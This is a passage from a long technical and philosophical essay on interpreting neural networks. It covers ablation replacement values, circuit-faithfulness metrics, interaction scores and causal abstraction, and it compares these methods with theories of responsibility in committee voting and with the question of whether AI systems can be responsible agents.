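Ahmad and colleagues point out that the usual replacement values don't let the researcher control how much the signal changes. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 4. Replacing 6 with zero turns the signal for "true" into a signal for "false" that is twice as strong as the normal one, because zero is twice as far from neutral as 2. Replacing 2 with zero doubles the signal for "false" instead of removing it.

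The choice of method strongly affects the scores of whole circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the best-known circuit for IOI, which originally recovered 87 per cent of the model's gap between the two names. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero. Cutting edges instead of whole components raised the score, while using values from another input instead of averages lowered it. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. A circuit can score too high if it omits components that push against the answer.

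Miller and colleagues argue that different replacement values test different tasks. In one of their examples, a small network compiled from a known program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero destroys information that the network uses. Whether the edge belongs to the correct circuit depends on whether working out the position is part of the task. They also recommend zeros for studying how a model decides to output a name at all, and averages for studying which name it chooses.

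*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits. One of its scores is the gap between a circuit's performance and the whole network's, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so zero is best. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues ran edge attribution patching (EAP) on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, replacing components' values with values from an altered input, with averages, or with a constant chosen to minimise the model's errors.

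| Model | Altered input | Average | Error-minimising constant | Random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

The choice of replacement values made a large difference in GPT-2 Small but little in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues expected values from an altered input to do best because they evaluated every circuit with such values.

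Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, then scored how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the others. Measuring each edge's effect exactly, one at a time, scored 0.28, while random rankings scored 0.44. They suggest that this method may have been hurt by using fewer examples, but also that the edges' separate effects may poorly predict what happens when several edges are missing.

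Removing everything outside a circuit also changes the conditions in which the remaining components work. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. In 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method, a standard test of this kind gave the higher score to the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well. Even a circuit that reproduces the behaviour well may not describe a single mechanism. When *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of two tasks that a model handles differently, existing methods returned one circuit for both.

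A simple precaution is to repeat the experiment with another replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this for its main tests, using averages as well as zeros.

### What removal tests establish when components oppose the decision

In the three-head panel, noising with zeros shows that the answer "yes" depended on every head. Denoising shows that restoring any one or two heads was not enough to bring that answer back. A faithful explanation of the decision that covers such changes has to include both facts.

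These tests do not show that the panel overruled its heads, because a network that takes a unanimous vote responds the same way to every removal and restoration of whole heads. To find head A's verdict, a researcher can use the same patching tools to overwrite the outputs of heads B and C with head A's output. The panel then outputs "no", whereas the unanimous network still outputs "yes". The method needs only one run per head. It works best for heads in the same layer, which do not take one another's outputs as input. Even there, the copied outputs may form a combination that never occurred in training, so the network's response may be unreliable.

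Removing single connections shows how the panel reached "yes". Cutting the connection from head A to the first or second hidden unit changes the answer, but cutting its connection to the third does not. Repeating this for the other heads shows that each unit depends on a different pair of heads.

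## Responsibility when every member opposed the outcome

Removing any one head from the three-head panel changes the panel's answer, even though every head's verdict goes against that answer. Members of a committee can be in the same position, and philosophers disagree about whether any of them is then responsible for the result. Part of the dispute is whether people can cause an outcome they oppose, which is relevant to premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that a list of parts cannot explain a decision if all their verdicts go against it.

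### A pay cut that no employee supported

Pettit's argument uses a longer version of his workplace example. Three employees vote on three questions, and will give up some of their pay to buy a safety device only if a majority answers "yes" to each. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, set out the votes:

| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up pay? |
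|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Employee B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pattern is the same as in Nehring's panel. Pettit imagines the spouses of the less-well-off workers complaining that the cut is unfair. In his view, they cannot blame any employee personally, because each can reply that he or she opposed it. He adds that the employees could not have foreseen the procedure's likely effect. The spouses can therefore blame only the group as a whole.

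A responsibility void is an outcome of a group's choices for which no individual member is responsible. Pettit calls this a problem of "no hands", in contrast to the political theorist Dennis Thompson's problem of "many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to tell who is responsible. Pettit thinks groups must bear responsibility themselves, since otherwise people could organise their affairs so that nobody answered for the harm they did. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some organised groups are moral agents, and that their responsibility does not reduce to that of their members.

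### Causing an outcome while opposing it

Braham and van Hees reply that Pettit's conclusion depends on an assumption he does not state. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

- *Agency*: the person made an autonomous choice.
- *Causal contribution*: what the person did was a causal factor in the outcome.
- *Avoidance*: the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

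They judge causal contribution by the NESS test, which comes from legal theory and stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An action is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that guarantees the outcome but would not do so without that action. Suppose three walkers lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. None of them is pivotal, but each belongs to a pair that is enough for the rescue and would not be enough without them, so all three are causes.

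The employees pass this test too. Their votes together guarantee the pay cut. Without employee A's votes, the first two questions would each have one "yes" and one "no", so the remaining votes would not guarantee the cut. The same is true of the other two employees. So each employee helped cause the cut by voting "yes" on two questions, despite opposing it.

The dispute is therefore about avoidance. Braham and van Hees define the *avoidance potential* of an option as the number of feasible combinations of other people's choices in which the option would not be a cause of the outcome. A person who caused an outcome is responsible for it if a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential, even if the person could not have prevented the outcome. If two snipers shoot the same victim and either shot would have been fatal, each could have avoided being a cause of the death by not firing,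 even if the other was certain to fire.

An employee who votes "no" on all three questions cannot be a cause of the pay cut. The employees' responsibility then depends on whether it is reasonable to expect them to vote against their own judgment. If they may vote only as they judge, none of them had a better alternative and Pettit is right, but if they may vote untruthfully, all three are responsible.

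In 2009 Braham and van Hees left this question open. They were reluctant to expect untruthful votes on factual matters, especially from people chosen for their expertise, but thought such votes might be acceptable when values or interests are at stake. They also mentioned a different objection from the philosopher Frank Hindriks, who argues that people can always be expected to state the truth, whatever they believe, and so are responsible for their factual errors. In Pettit's example, each premise had the support of two employees, so if the cut was unjustified because one of the premises was false, at least two employees made a factual error.

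Braham and van Hees take a firmer position in a later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), where they hold that untruthful voting is a reasonable alternative. They call Pettit's case a "normative void" because it arises only if a moral rule forbids such votes.

Their reply assumes that everyone knows which outcome follows from which votes, so it does not address Pettit's point that the employees could not foresee the procedure's effect. An employee who doesn't know how the committee will combine the answers has no reason to consider voting "no" on every question.

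### Voids that remain when members may vote as they like

In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) ask whether responsibility voids can occur even if members are free to vote untruthfully. They study groups of three or more members who vote on several criteria and apply a fixed rule to the results. The members know the rule but have no information about how the others will vote.

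One vote *weakly dominates* another for avoiding a decision if, across all the ways the rest of the group could vote, it avoids the decision whenever the other vote does and in at least one case where the other does not. A vote *maximally avoids* a decision if no other vote weakly dominates it. Members are responsible for the group's decision if their votes did not maximally avoid it, so a void occurs when the group makes a decision that every member's vote maximally avoids.

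Their main example is a committee that invites a job candidate to an interview only if majorities find that she is a good researcher, a good teacher and willing to do her administrative duties. The three members' votes split as the employees' did, so the committee invites her although none of them thinks she qualifies. Only a vote of "no" on every criterion maximally avoids an invitation. The committee cannot issue one unless at least two members vote "yes" on something, so someone is always responsible for it. In this case all three members are responsible. They would also be responsible if they had all voted "yes" on everything, although none of them could then have changed the result alone.

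This standard is demanding because only voting "yes" on every criterion maximally avoids a rejection, so no member can vote in a way that avoids responsibility for both possible decisions. A member who judges that two of the three criteria are met, and votes accordingly, is responsible whichever decision the committee makes. Duijf and Van De Putte acknowledge that their definition gives no special weight to a member's convictions.

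Another of their committees does produce a void. Three experts vote on whether a farm policy would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether society needs a surplus. The committee adopts the policy if it would not create inequality and the answers about surplus and need are the same. All three vote that the policy would not create inequality, that it would produce a surplus, and that society does not need one, so the committee rejects it.

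None of the experts could have cast a vote that was clearly better for avoiding the rejection. Suppose two of them agree that there would be no inequality but disagree about the surplus, so the third expert decides that question. A "yes" on surplus then leads to adoption if the other two agree that society needs a surplus, but to rejection if they agree that it does not. The effect of a vote on need likewise depends on how the others vote. The only answer that can never hurt the policy's chances is "no" on inequality, which all three experts gave. Each of them therefore maximally avoided the rejection, so none is responsible for it.

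Yet the experts' answers show that all three thought the committee should reject the policy. Everyone agreed with this decision and there is still a responsibility void, whereas the hiring committee has no void even though all its members opposed the outcome. On this account, then, opposing an outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for escaping responsibility for it. The seemingly odd result that nobody is responsible for a decision all three experts endorsed arises because responsibility, as defined here, depends only on how well a vote would avoid the outcome.

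Duijf and Van De Putte prove that a void for a given decision is impossible if the rule is *monotonic* with respect to that decision, meaning that each criterion can count only for it or only against it, whatever the results on the other criteria. Every criterion that matters then has one answer that can only help to avoid the decision, and a vote maximally avoids the decision only if it gives all those answers. If every member votes this way, the group's results on those criteria are as unfavourable to the decision as possible, so the group avoids it unless the rule makes it inevitable.

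Unlike the hiring rule, the farm rule is not monotonic, because a surplus can count for or against the policy. Some non-monotonic rules also exclude voids, so monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem assumes that no single member can settle a criterion against all the others.

Suppose the hiring committee changes its rule slightly, so that it invites candidates who meet all three criteria, rejects those who meet none, and discusses the rest at a meeting. Meeting one more criterion can now move a candidate into or out of the group to be discussed. Every possible vote therefore maximally avoids the decision to discuss a candidate, so nobody is ever responsible for it.

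### Responsibility for different features of an outcome

Even when there is no void, the people responsible for an outcome may be responsible for different features of it. Braham and van Hees call this *fragmentation*. In their example, a department must choose among two social choice theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. The votes are tied three ways, and the chair breaks the tie by voting for Ben.

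A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist, because voting for Charlie would have made that less likely. This member is not responsible for the appointment of a man, because voting for Alice was the best way to avoid it. The reverse is true for a member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome.

Braham and van Hees prove that, with three or more possible outcomes, a procedure that always avoids both voids and fragmentation must have a dictator, someone who can bring about any outcome whatever the others do. They would rather accept fragmentation than voids, because a void could let managers escape responsibility for a serious corporate harm.

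Responsibility voids can also occur without voting. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to choose between two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because neither had an option that made it less likely.

The theorem does not apply to the pay cut, which has only two possible outcomes. It also treats every feature of an outcome as relevant, however trivial. Braham and van Hees concede that some features do not matter, but point out that their proof does not use every feature.

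Other definitions of responsibility lead to different conclusions about dictators. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses a counterfactual definition and proves that a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which every possible course of the decision includes a point where one agent, not necessarily the same one each time, has complete control. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that only elected dictatorships prevent responsibility from being diffused among several agents. The hiring committee has no dictator of either kind, yet it has no voids on Duijf and Van De Putte's definition, which depends on whether members did their best to avoid the outcome.

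### Degrees of responsibility

The NESS test gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it treats a voter in a landslide like a voter in a close election. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close each cause came to being pivotal:

degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this cause alone. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins 11–0, *k* is 5 for each voter, because five others must switch to make the result 6–5 and each remaining supporter pivotal.

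| Decision | *k* | Degree of each supporter or head |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 majority vote | 5 | 1/6 |
| 6–5 majority vote | 0 | 1 |
| 3–0 majority vote | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three-head panel, with zeros as replacements | 0 | 1 |

Each head on the panel has the highest possible degree of responsibility, although its own verdict goes against the answer. Each voter in a 3–0 decision has only half as much, despite agreeing with the outcome. The degree therefore measures how much the outcome depended on a part, not whether that part agreed with it.

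Unlike Shapley values, these degrees do not have to add up to a fixed total. They sum to 3 in the panel and 1.5 in the 3–0 vote. They can therefore distinguish the AND and OR networks, which had identical Shapley values. Each component has a degree of 1 in the AND network and 1/2 in the OR network. But like removal tests, the degrees cannot distinguish the panel from a unanimous vote.

The result also depends on how the analyst models the situation. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she had not thrown. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the shattering depends on her throw only if Billy does not throw. Billy's degree is 0, because his rock never hit the bottle. If the model recorded only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws would count as causes. The model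 must also record which rock hit to distinguish them.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this dependence on the model an advantage because it focuses debate on which model better represents the world. Analysts face the same choice of model with self-repair. A backup head that activates only when the main head fails is in Billy's position. If an analyst records only which heads are present and what the network answers, the main head and the backup look the same, because either is enough to produce the answer. Recording what each head wrote in the normal run distinguishes them.

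Chockler and Halpern define blame differently, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

### What carries over to components

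A component has no beliefs, so it cannot be blamed in this sense. It can still have a degree of responsibility, because Chockler and Halpern's definition deliberately leaves out intentions and alternative actions, which they consider necessary for moral judgments. Researchers already apply the definition to systems that are not agents. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) discusses its use in formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a system meets its specification.

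Causal contribution also carries over. Under the NESS test, all three components of a 3–0 majority are causes, as are all three walkers. Removing the components one at a time identifies none of them as a cause. In the panel, the three heads together guarantee "yes", and the answer requires all three.

The heads are therefore causes of an answer that contradicts each one's verdict, just as the employees caused a pay cut they all opposed. This weakens premise 3, which gets much of its appeal from the idea that a part whose verdict goes against a decision cannot help explain it. Pettit's argument does not support the premise either. He concludes only that the employees are not to blame for the cut, and their votes could still have caused it.

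Fragmentation also has a counterpart in networks. In the Colosseum example, the network would answer "Rome" without the country component and "Spain" without the Colosseum component. The country component is therefore responsible for the answer being a country, and the Colosseum component is responsible for the answer being connected with the Colosseum. Giving each component a single score for its contribution to "Italy" would hide this difference.

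A component has no agency, since it does not choose its output. It also has no reasonable alternatives. An employee who voted "yes" could have voted "no" in the same situation, but a head can compute only one output from a given input. If an analyst reports that the panel would have answered "no" had head A written zeros, the analyst chose the zeros. In a causal test, this replacement value plays the role that the alternative vote plays in a judgment of responsibility.

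Duijf and Van De Putte's theorem suggests when this choice is straightforward. The panel is monotonic, meaning an extra 1 from any head can only help "yes", so zeros are the replacement least favourable to "yes" whatever the other heads write. But if a network compares two signals and answers "yes" when they match, as the farm committee does with surplus and need, no single replacement is always the least favourable, because whether a component's output helps "yes" depends on what the others write.

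### Untruthful votes and unrealistic replacements

The dispute over untruthful votes resembles the dispute over unrealistic ablations. This is only an analogy, but in both the result depends on which alternatives are allowed. Pettit's employees have no better option if they may only vote truthfully. Similarly, a component may appear to have no effect if the analyst considers only outputs it produces on ordinary inputs. Experiments on circuits have shown that the value used to replace a component's output can change the results.

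Suppose, as an extreme case, that on ordinary inputs head A of the panel varies only on causation, head B only on duty, and head C only on negligence, and that each head always writes 1 for the other two premises. If the analyst allows only ordinary outputs as replacements, no replacement can change the answer, because at least two heads always write 1 for each premise. Every head then has a degree of responsibility of 0, whereas replacing outputs with zeros gives every head a degree of 1.

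Both results are correct. The zeros show that the answer needs all three heads. The ordinary outputs show that it did not depend on what the heads detected in this input, because the network answers "yes" to every ordinary input.

Chockler and Halpern discuss a version of their definition that permits this kind of restriction. It considers only "allowable" settings, so an unreasonable contingency cannot establish that something was a cause. In the example with the rocks, it could exclude a case in which Billy throws but misses, because the example assumes that his aim is perfect.

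The analogy fails because the reasons someone might exclude an alternative differ. People object to untruthful votes on moral grounds, since nobody doubts what effect such votes would have under the committee's rules. Unrealistic replacement values are a problem of evidence, because they may cause later components to behave in ways they never do on ordinary inputs. An analyst can report the results for several replacement values and state what each one tests, but anyone judging whether an employee is to blame has to decide which votes were reasonable.

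### Treating the whole system as a responsible agent

Pettit argues from the members' lack of responsibility to the group's responsibility. A similar argument for AI would hold that the network is responsible because none of its components is. But a network's components are never candidates for responsibility, even when their outputs all favor its answer, so the case for the network's responsibility is no stronger when their outputs all count against it. Someone making this argument would have to show that the network as a whole is the right kind of agent.

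List compares AI systems with corporations because both are non-human, goal-directed agents. He tentatively defends the view that AI systems might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. He also considers whether they could have a stronger moral status if they became conscious, but calls this possibility "very hypothetical".

Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, criticises the regulation List proposes. List worries that treating AI systems as agents could leave gaps in human responsibility, so he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they are designed to act morally or if someone has agreed to take on liability. Da Silva considers the demand for moral AI too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. He also argues that agreements to transfer liability can fill the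 gaps only by relying on separately justified norms of group responsibility. He concludes that AI requires no special norms.

People may also be responsible for what a network does. Braham and van Hees point out that a committee member who voted against a decision may still be responsible for it if the analysis includes her earlier choice to join. A similarly wider analysis of a network would include the people who trained and deployed it. Unlike the network's components, they made choices and had alternatives.

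PhilEvents' *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, the announcement of a July 2025 workshop in Oxford, raises the question of whether work on corporate transparency and accountability could clarify what kind of explainability we should want from AI. A corporation can be held accountable for a decision without being transparent about how it was made. A court might hold a company liable without finding out how each director voted, but explaining the board's decision would still require the votes and the rule for combining them.

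## Explanations that include the rule of combination

An explanation of a network's decision, like an explanation of a board's, can state how the parts combine as well as what each one contributed. Researchers have tried scoring both groups of components and single ones, matching the network to a simpler algorithm, and treating neurons as reasons that add up.

### Scores for groups of components

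An interaction score measures what a group of components achieves together beyond what its members and smaller subgroups account for. With *v* as the payoff from the Shapley value, and ∅ for no active components, the interaction of components 1 and 2 is

*v*(12) − *v*(1) − *v*(2) + *v*(∅)

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the interaction score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when the answer needs both components (AND), and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either is enough (OR). The score therefore distinguishes the two networks, even though they have the same Shapley values.

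The score for three components follows the same pattern:

*v*(123) − *v*(12) − *v*(13) − *v*(23) + *v*(1) + *v*(2) + *v*(3) − *v*(∅)

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give the general formula, in which the signs alternate with the size of the subgroup. It produces these terms for four familiar networks:

| Network | Each component | Each pair | All three |
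|---|---|---|---|
| Two components, AND | 0 | +1 | – |
| Two components, OR | +1 | −1 | – |
| Three-head panel | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Majority vote, 3–0 | 0 | +1 | −2 |

The network's result with a given set of components active is *v*(∅) plus the terms for every group within that set. For example, with all three voters active, the majority vote has three pairs at +1 and a trio at −2, which add up to 1. The full list of terms therefore determines the result after any removal. The Shapley value loses this information because it divides each group's term equally among its members. In the majority vote, each component gets half of two pair terms and a third of the trio's term, so its value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3. In the panel, each head gets a third of a single term, which is also 1/3.

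Interaction scores also distinguish exclusive-or from simple addition, two rules that look the same when noising is compared with denoising. The pair term is −2 for exclusive-or and zero for addition.

The interaction terms depend on how the analyst measures the result. If the measure is the gap between "yes" and "no", the AND and OR versions of the toy divisibility network both have an interaction of zero, because each adds two contributions to a constant. By the same measure, every pair of heads in the panel has an interaction of 1 and the trio has an interaction of 0. These pairwise terms are closer to the panel's mechanism than the single trio term, because each pair of heads activates one of the three hidden units.

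The heads' own verdicts cannot be worked out from even a complete list of terms on the gap. Suppose three heads each write a 1 to the same place, and hidden units convert totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 0, 1 and 3 before the readout subtracts 2.5. This network has the same gap as the panel for every set of active heads, so all the interaction scores match. But because its heads are identical, each one's verdict is "yes", whereas every head in the panel has the verdict "no".

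### Interactions in trained networks

Experiments usually start from the intact network and remove components, which reverses the signs. In the AND network, removing both components causes damage of 1, less than the total of 2 from removing each separately. In the OR network, removing both causes damage of 1, although removing either alone causes none. Joint damage greater than the sum of the separate damages is therefore a sign that components can replace one another.

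The name movers in GPT-2 Small and their backups fit this description. By contrast, Gong and colleagues found that the effects of a random set of the same size were roughly additive. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports a similar overlap among the same model's early MLP layers when the task is to complete a range of years with a later year. Across 1,000 pairs of prompts, the third MLP layer mattered more when the second or fourth was missing, and the second and fourth each mattered more when the third was missing.

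Removing all the inputs to an AND gate together has a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, because removing any one input already does all the damage. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed eight groups of three features from a model trained on data from individual cells. Of 5,000 effects on other features, 94.1 per cent were smaller than the sum of the single effects and only 0.14 per cent were larger. The paper infers that the model has no gates that need several of these features at once, but the result is, if anything, evidence for joint dependence.

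### Reducing the number of runs

Calculating every term for *n* components requires 2ⁿ runs of the network. Ten components require 1,024 runs and twenty require over a million, and a large language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads. An analyst could score only pairs, but this would miss or distort effects that depend on three components together.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove this for a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. If random values replace the missing inputs, knowing two inputs does not help predict the output. One family of pair scores assigns every pair a score of zero, while another spreads the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of 1/4 or −1/4. They stress that the theorem concerns this kind of function and is not a general impossibility result.

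One method describes each component by three numbers instead of one. Uniqueness is the smallest improvement the component makes when it joins any set of the others. Redundancy is the improvement it makes alone minus that minimum, and synergy is its largest improvement minus the one it makes alone. In tests on ten heads in GPT-2, the method separated backup heads from heads that work together.

This profile is still the same for the panel and the 3–0 majority. With zeros as replacements, each component in both networks yields an improvement of 0 alone, never less than 0, and at most 1 with other components, so its profile is 0, 0 and 1. Aghilar and colleagues also define synergy and redundancy for pairs, which differ between the two networks. A pair of heads in the panel shows only synergy, whereas a pair of voters in the majority shows synergy when the third voter is absent and redundancy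 when it is present.

Other methods reduce the computation needed by assuming that most interactions are negligible. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) rewrites a model's results as a sum of terms for groups of inputs and searches for the few large ones. It handles about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier methods. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", it finds the double negative "never fails", whereas scores for individual words treat "never" and "fails" as separately positive. When random parts of the input were hidden, it predicted the model's output up to 20 per cent more accurately than scores for individual inputs did. It can fail if there are many large terms.

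In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed that when a large group has a strong interaction, its smaller subgroups usually do too. They therefore trained decision trees to imitate the model and read the interactions off the trees, which cut the number of model runs needed by about 90%. They applied the method to attention heads in three groups of layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measuring accuracy on history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the effect in the last three layers than in the first three. Removing heads based on the method's scores left a more accurate model than removing them based on a method that ignores interactions.

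That is good evidence that the interactions are real, but the scores strictly describe the trees, not the network. Thies and colleagues point this out and estimate the remaining error separately. Their method had lower error than two leading alternatives across 54 datasets. The correction becomes noisy for larger groups, so they recommend it mainly when there are fewer than 30 components. Even when the results are accurate, people find interactions harder to interpret than single scores, as both Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues concede.

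### Matching a network to a simpler algorithm

Causal abstraction states the rule directly. A researcher proposes an algorithm with a few named variables, assigns part of the network to each variable, and tests whether changing that part has the effect the algorithm predicts. The toy network for divisibility by 6 shows how the test works:

1. Propose an algorithm that records whether a number is even, records whether it is divisible by 3, and outputs "true" if both hold. Assign the first component to "even" and the second to "divisible by 3".
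2. Choose two inputs, say 9 as the base and 4 as the source.
3. Run the algorithm on 9, but give "even" the value it has for 4, which is "yes". Since 9 is divisible by 3, the algorithm outputs "true".
4. Run the network on 9, but replace the first component's output with its output for 4, which is 1. The gap is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the network also outputs "true".
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The share of pairs on which the two outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

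Neither 4 nor 9 is divisible by 6, so the algorithm has correctly predicted an answer that the network does not give for either input alone. A rival algorithm in which the first component already encodes whether the input is divisible by 6 would wrongly predict "false" after this swap.

For the three-head panel, a researcher could assign each hidden unit to the majority finding on one premise, with the rule that the answer is "yes" if all three findings are "yes". Any swap of hidden units between runs then gives the answer that the rule predicts. An algorithm that assigns each head to a judge's final verdict fails, because the same three verdicts can occur with either answer.

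In trained networks, a variable may be spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore often use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some of those numbers and convert the result back. In distributed alignment search, a program adjusts the map so that the results of the swaps match the algorithm as often as possible, and researchers then test the map on new pairs of inputs.

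### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation of the same network can score perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, then searched it as exhaustively as they could. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly with everything else removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also tried two algorithms with the swap test and found 159 perfect assignments of the variables to parts of the network, including some for each algorithm.

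The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

Some of these explanations conflict less than the counts suggest. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If two components are joined by OR, a circuit with either one reproduces the answer, and an explanation that lists both components and the OR rule accounts for both circuits. A neuron can also receive several gate labels because the analyst forces a number into a yes-or-no category. For example, a neuron that outputs the number of its two inputs that are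 on works as OR if the analyst treats any output above 0 as yes, and as AND if only 2 is treated as yes. It would be more accurate to report that the neuron counts its active inputs.

Other conflicts are real. For example, an algorithm that computes exclusive-or as "either, but not both" uses different intermediate steps from one that computes it as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that account for every state of the network and justify leaving components out. They also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. This view works if the explanations agree about what the network would do under the changes they cover. If they disagree,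 at least one is wrong, and a further experiment can identify it.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*: causal abstraction doesn't require alignment maps to be linear, and they prove that without a restriction of this kind, nearly any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has activations leading to each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables.

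An unrestricted map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can carry out the algorithm itself. Because the activations identify the input, the map can use them to calculate the value each variable should have. When a researcher swaps a variable's value, the map can convert the result into activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The test then succeeds even if the network never computed the variable.

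Their experiments show that such maps can also be learned. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items had the same relation, equal or unequal. With linear maps, the expected algorithm fit much less well in the third layer, but with nonlinear maps it fit nearly perfectly in every layer. A nonlinear map even reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

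They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. Before any training, when none of the models could do the task, nonlinear maps gave a perfect fit for models of every size. A researcher who looked only at the swap accuracy would have concluded that untrained networks use the algorithm.

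This is strong evidence that a high score is insufficient, but two checks would have exposed the false matches. The first is to test the same kind of map on an untrained network, which shows how much of the fit comes from the map alone. The second is to test on new material, since the learned maps failed on sentences whose names had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would generalise.

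Restricting the maps to linear ones blocks the proof, but the restriction needs a justification. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. But researchers have mostly searched with linear maps, so they may have missed such cases. Sutter and colleagues found that the fit of linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's real progress during training more closely than the fit of nonlinear maps did. They were inclined to take this as support for linear representation, but could not justify the inference formally.

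### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, take their rule of combination from philosophy. In their theory, reasons for belief add up like physical forces. The analyst chooses a set of situations, such as labelled images, and records a neuron's activation in each. The list of activations is the neuron's *reasons vector*. The reasons vector of a group is the sum of its members' vectors.

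To calculate how strongly a vector supports a proposition, the analyst starts with a probability for each situation, multiplies it by *e* raised to the activation in that situation, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The strength of support is half the logarithm of the ratio of the proposition's new odds to its old odds.

The method works as follows for the toy divisibility network, with four equally likely numbers:

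| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Support for "divisible by 6" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Second component | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.62 |

Both components support the proposition, and together they support it more than the sum of their separate strengths.

These strengths do not show whether the network requires both components. Lowering the constant against "true" from 1.5 to 0.5 turns AND into OR, but it raises the gap equally for every number, and the rescaling cancels the increase. The final gap therefore supports "divisible by 6" equally strongly in both networks. Hornischer and Leitgeb also offer a logical reading, in which a neuron represents the set of situations where its value is positive. This reading distinguishes the networks, because the gap is positive only for 6 in the AND network but for 3, 4 and 6 in the OR network.

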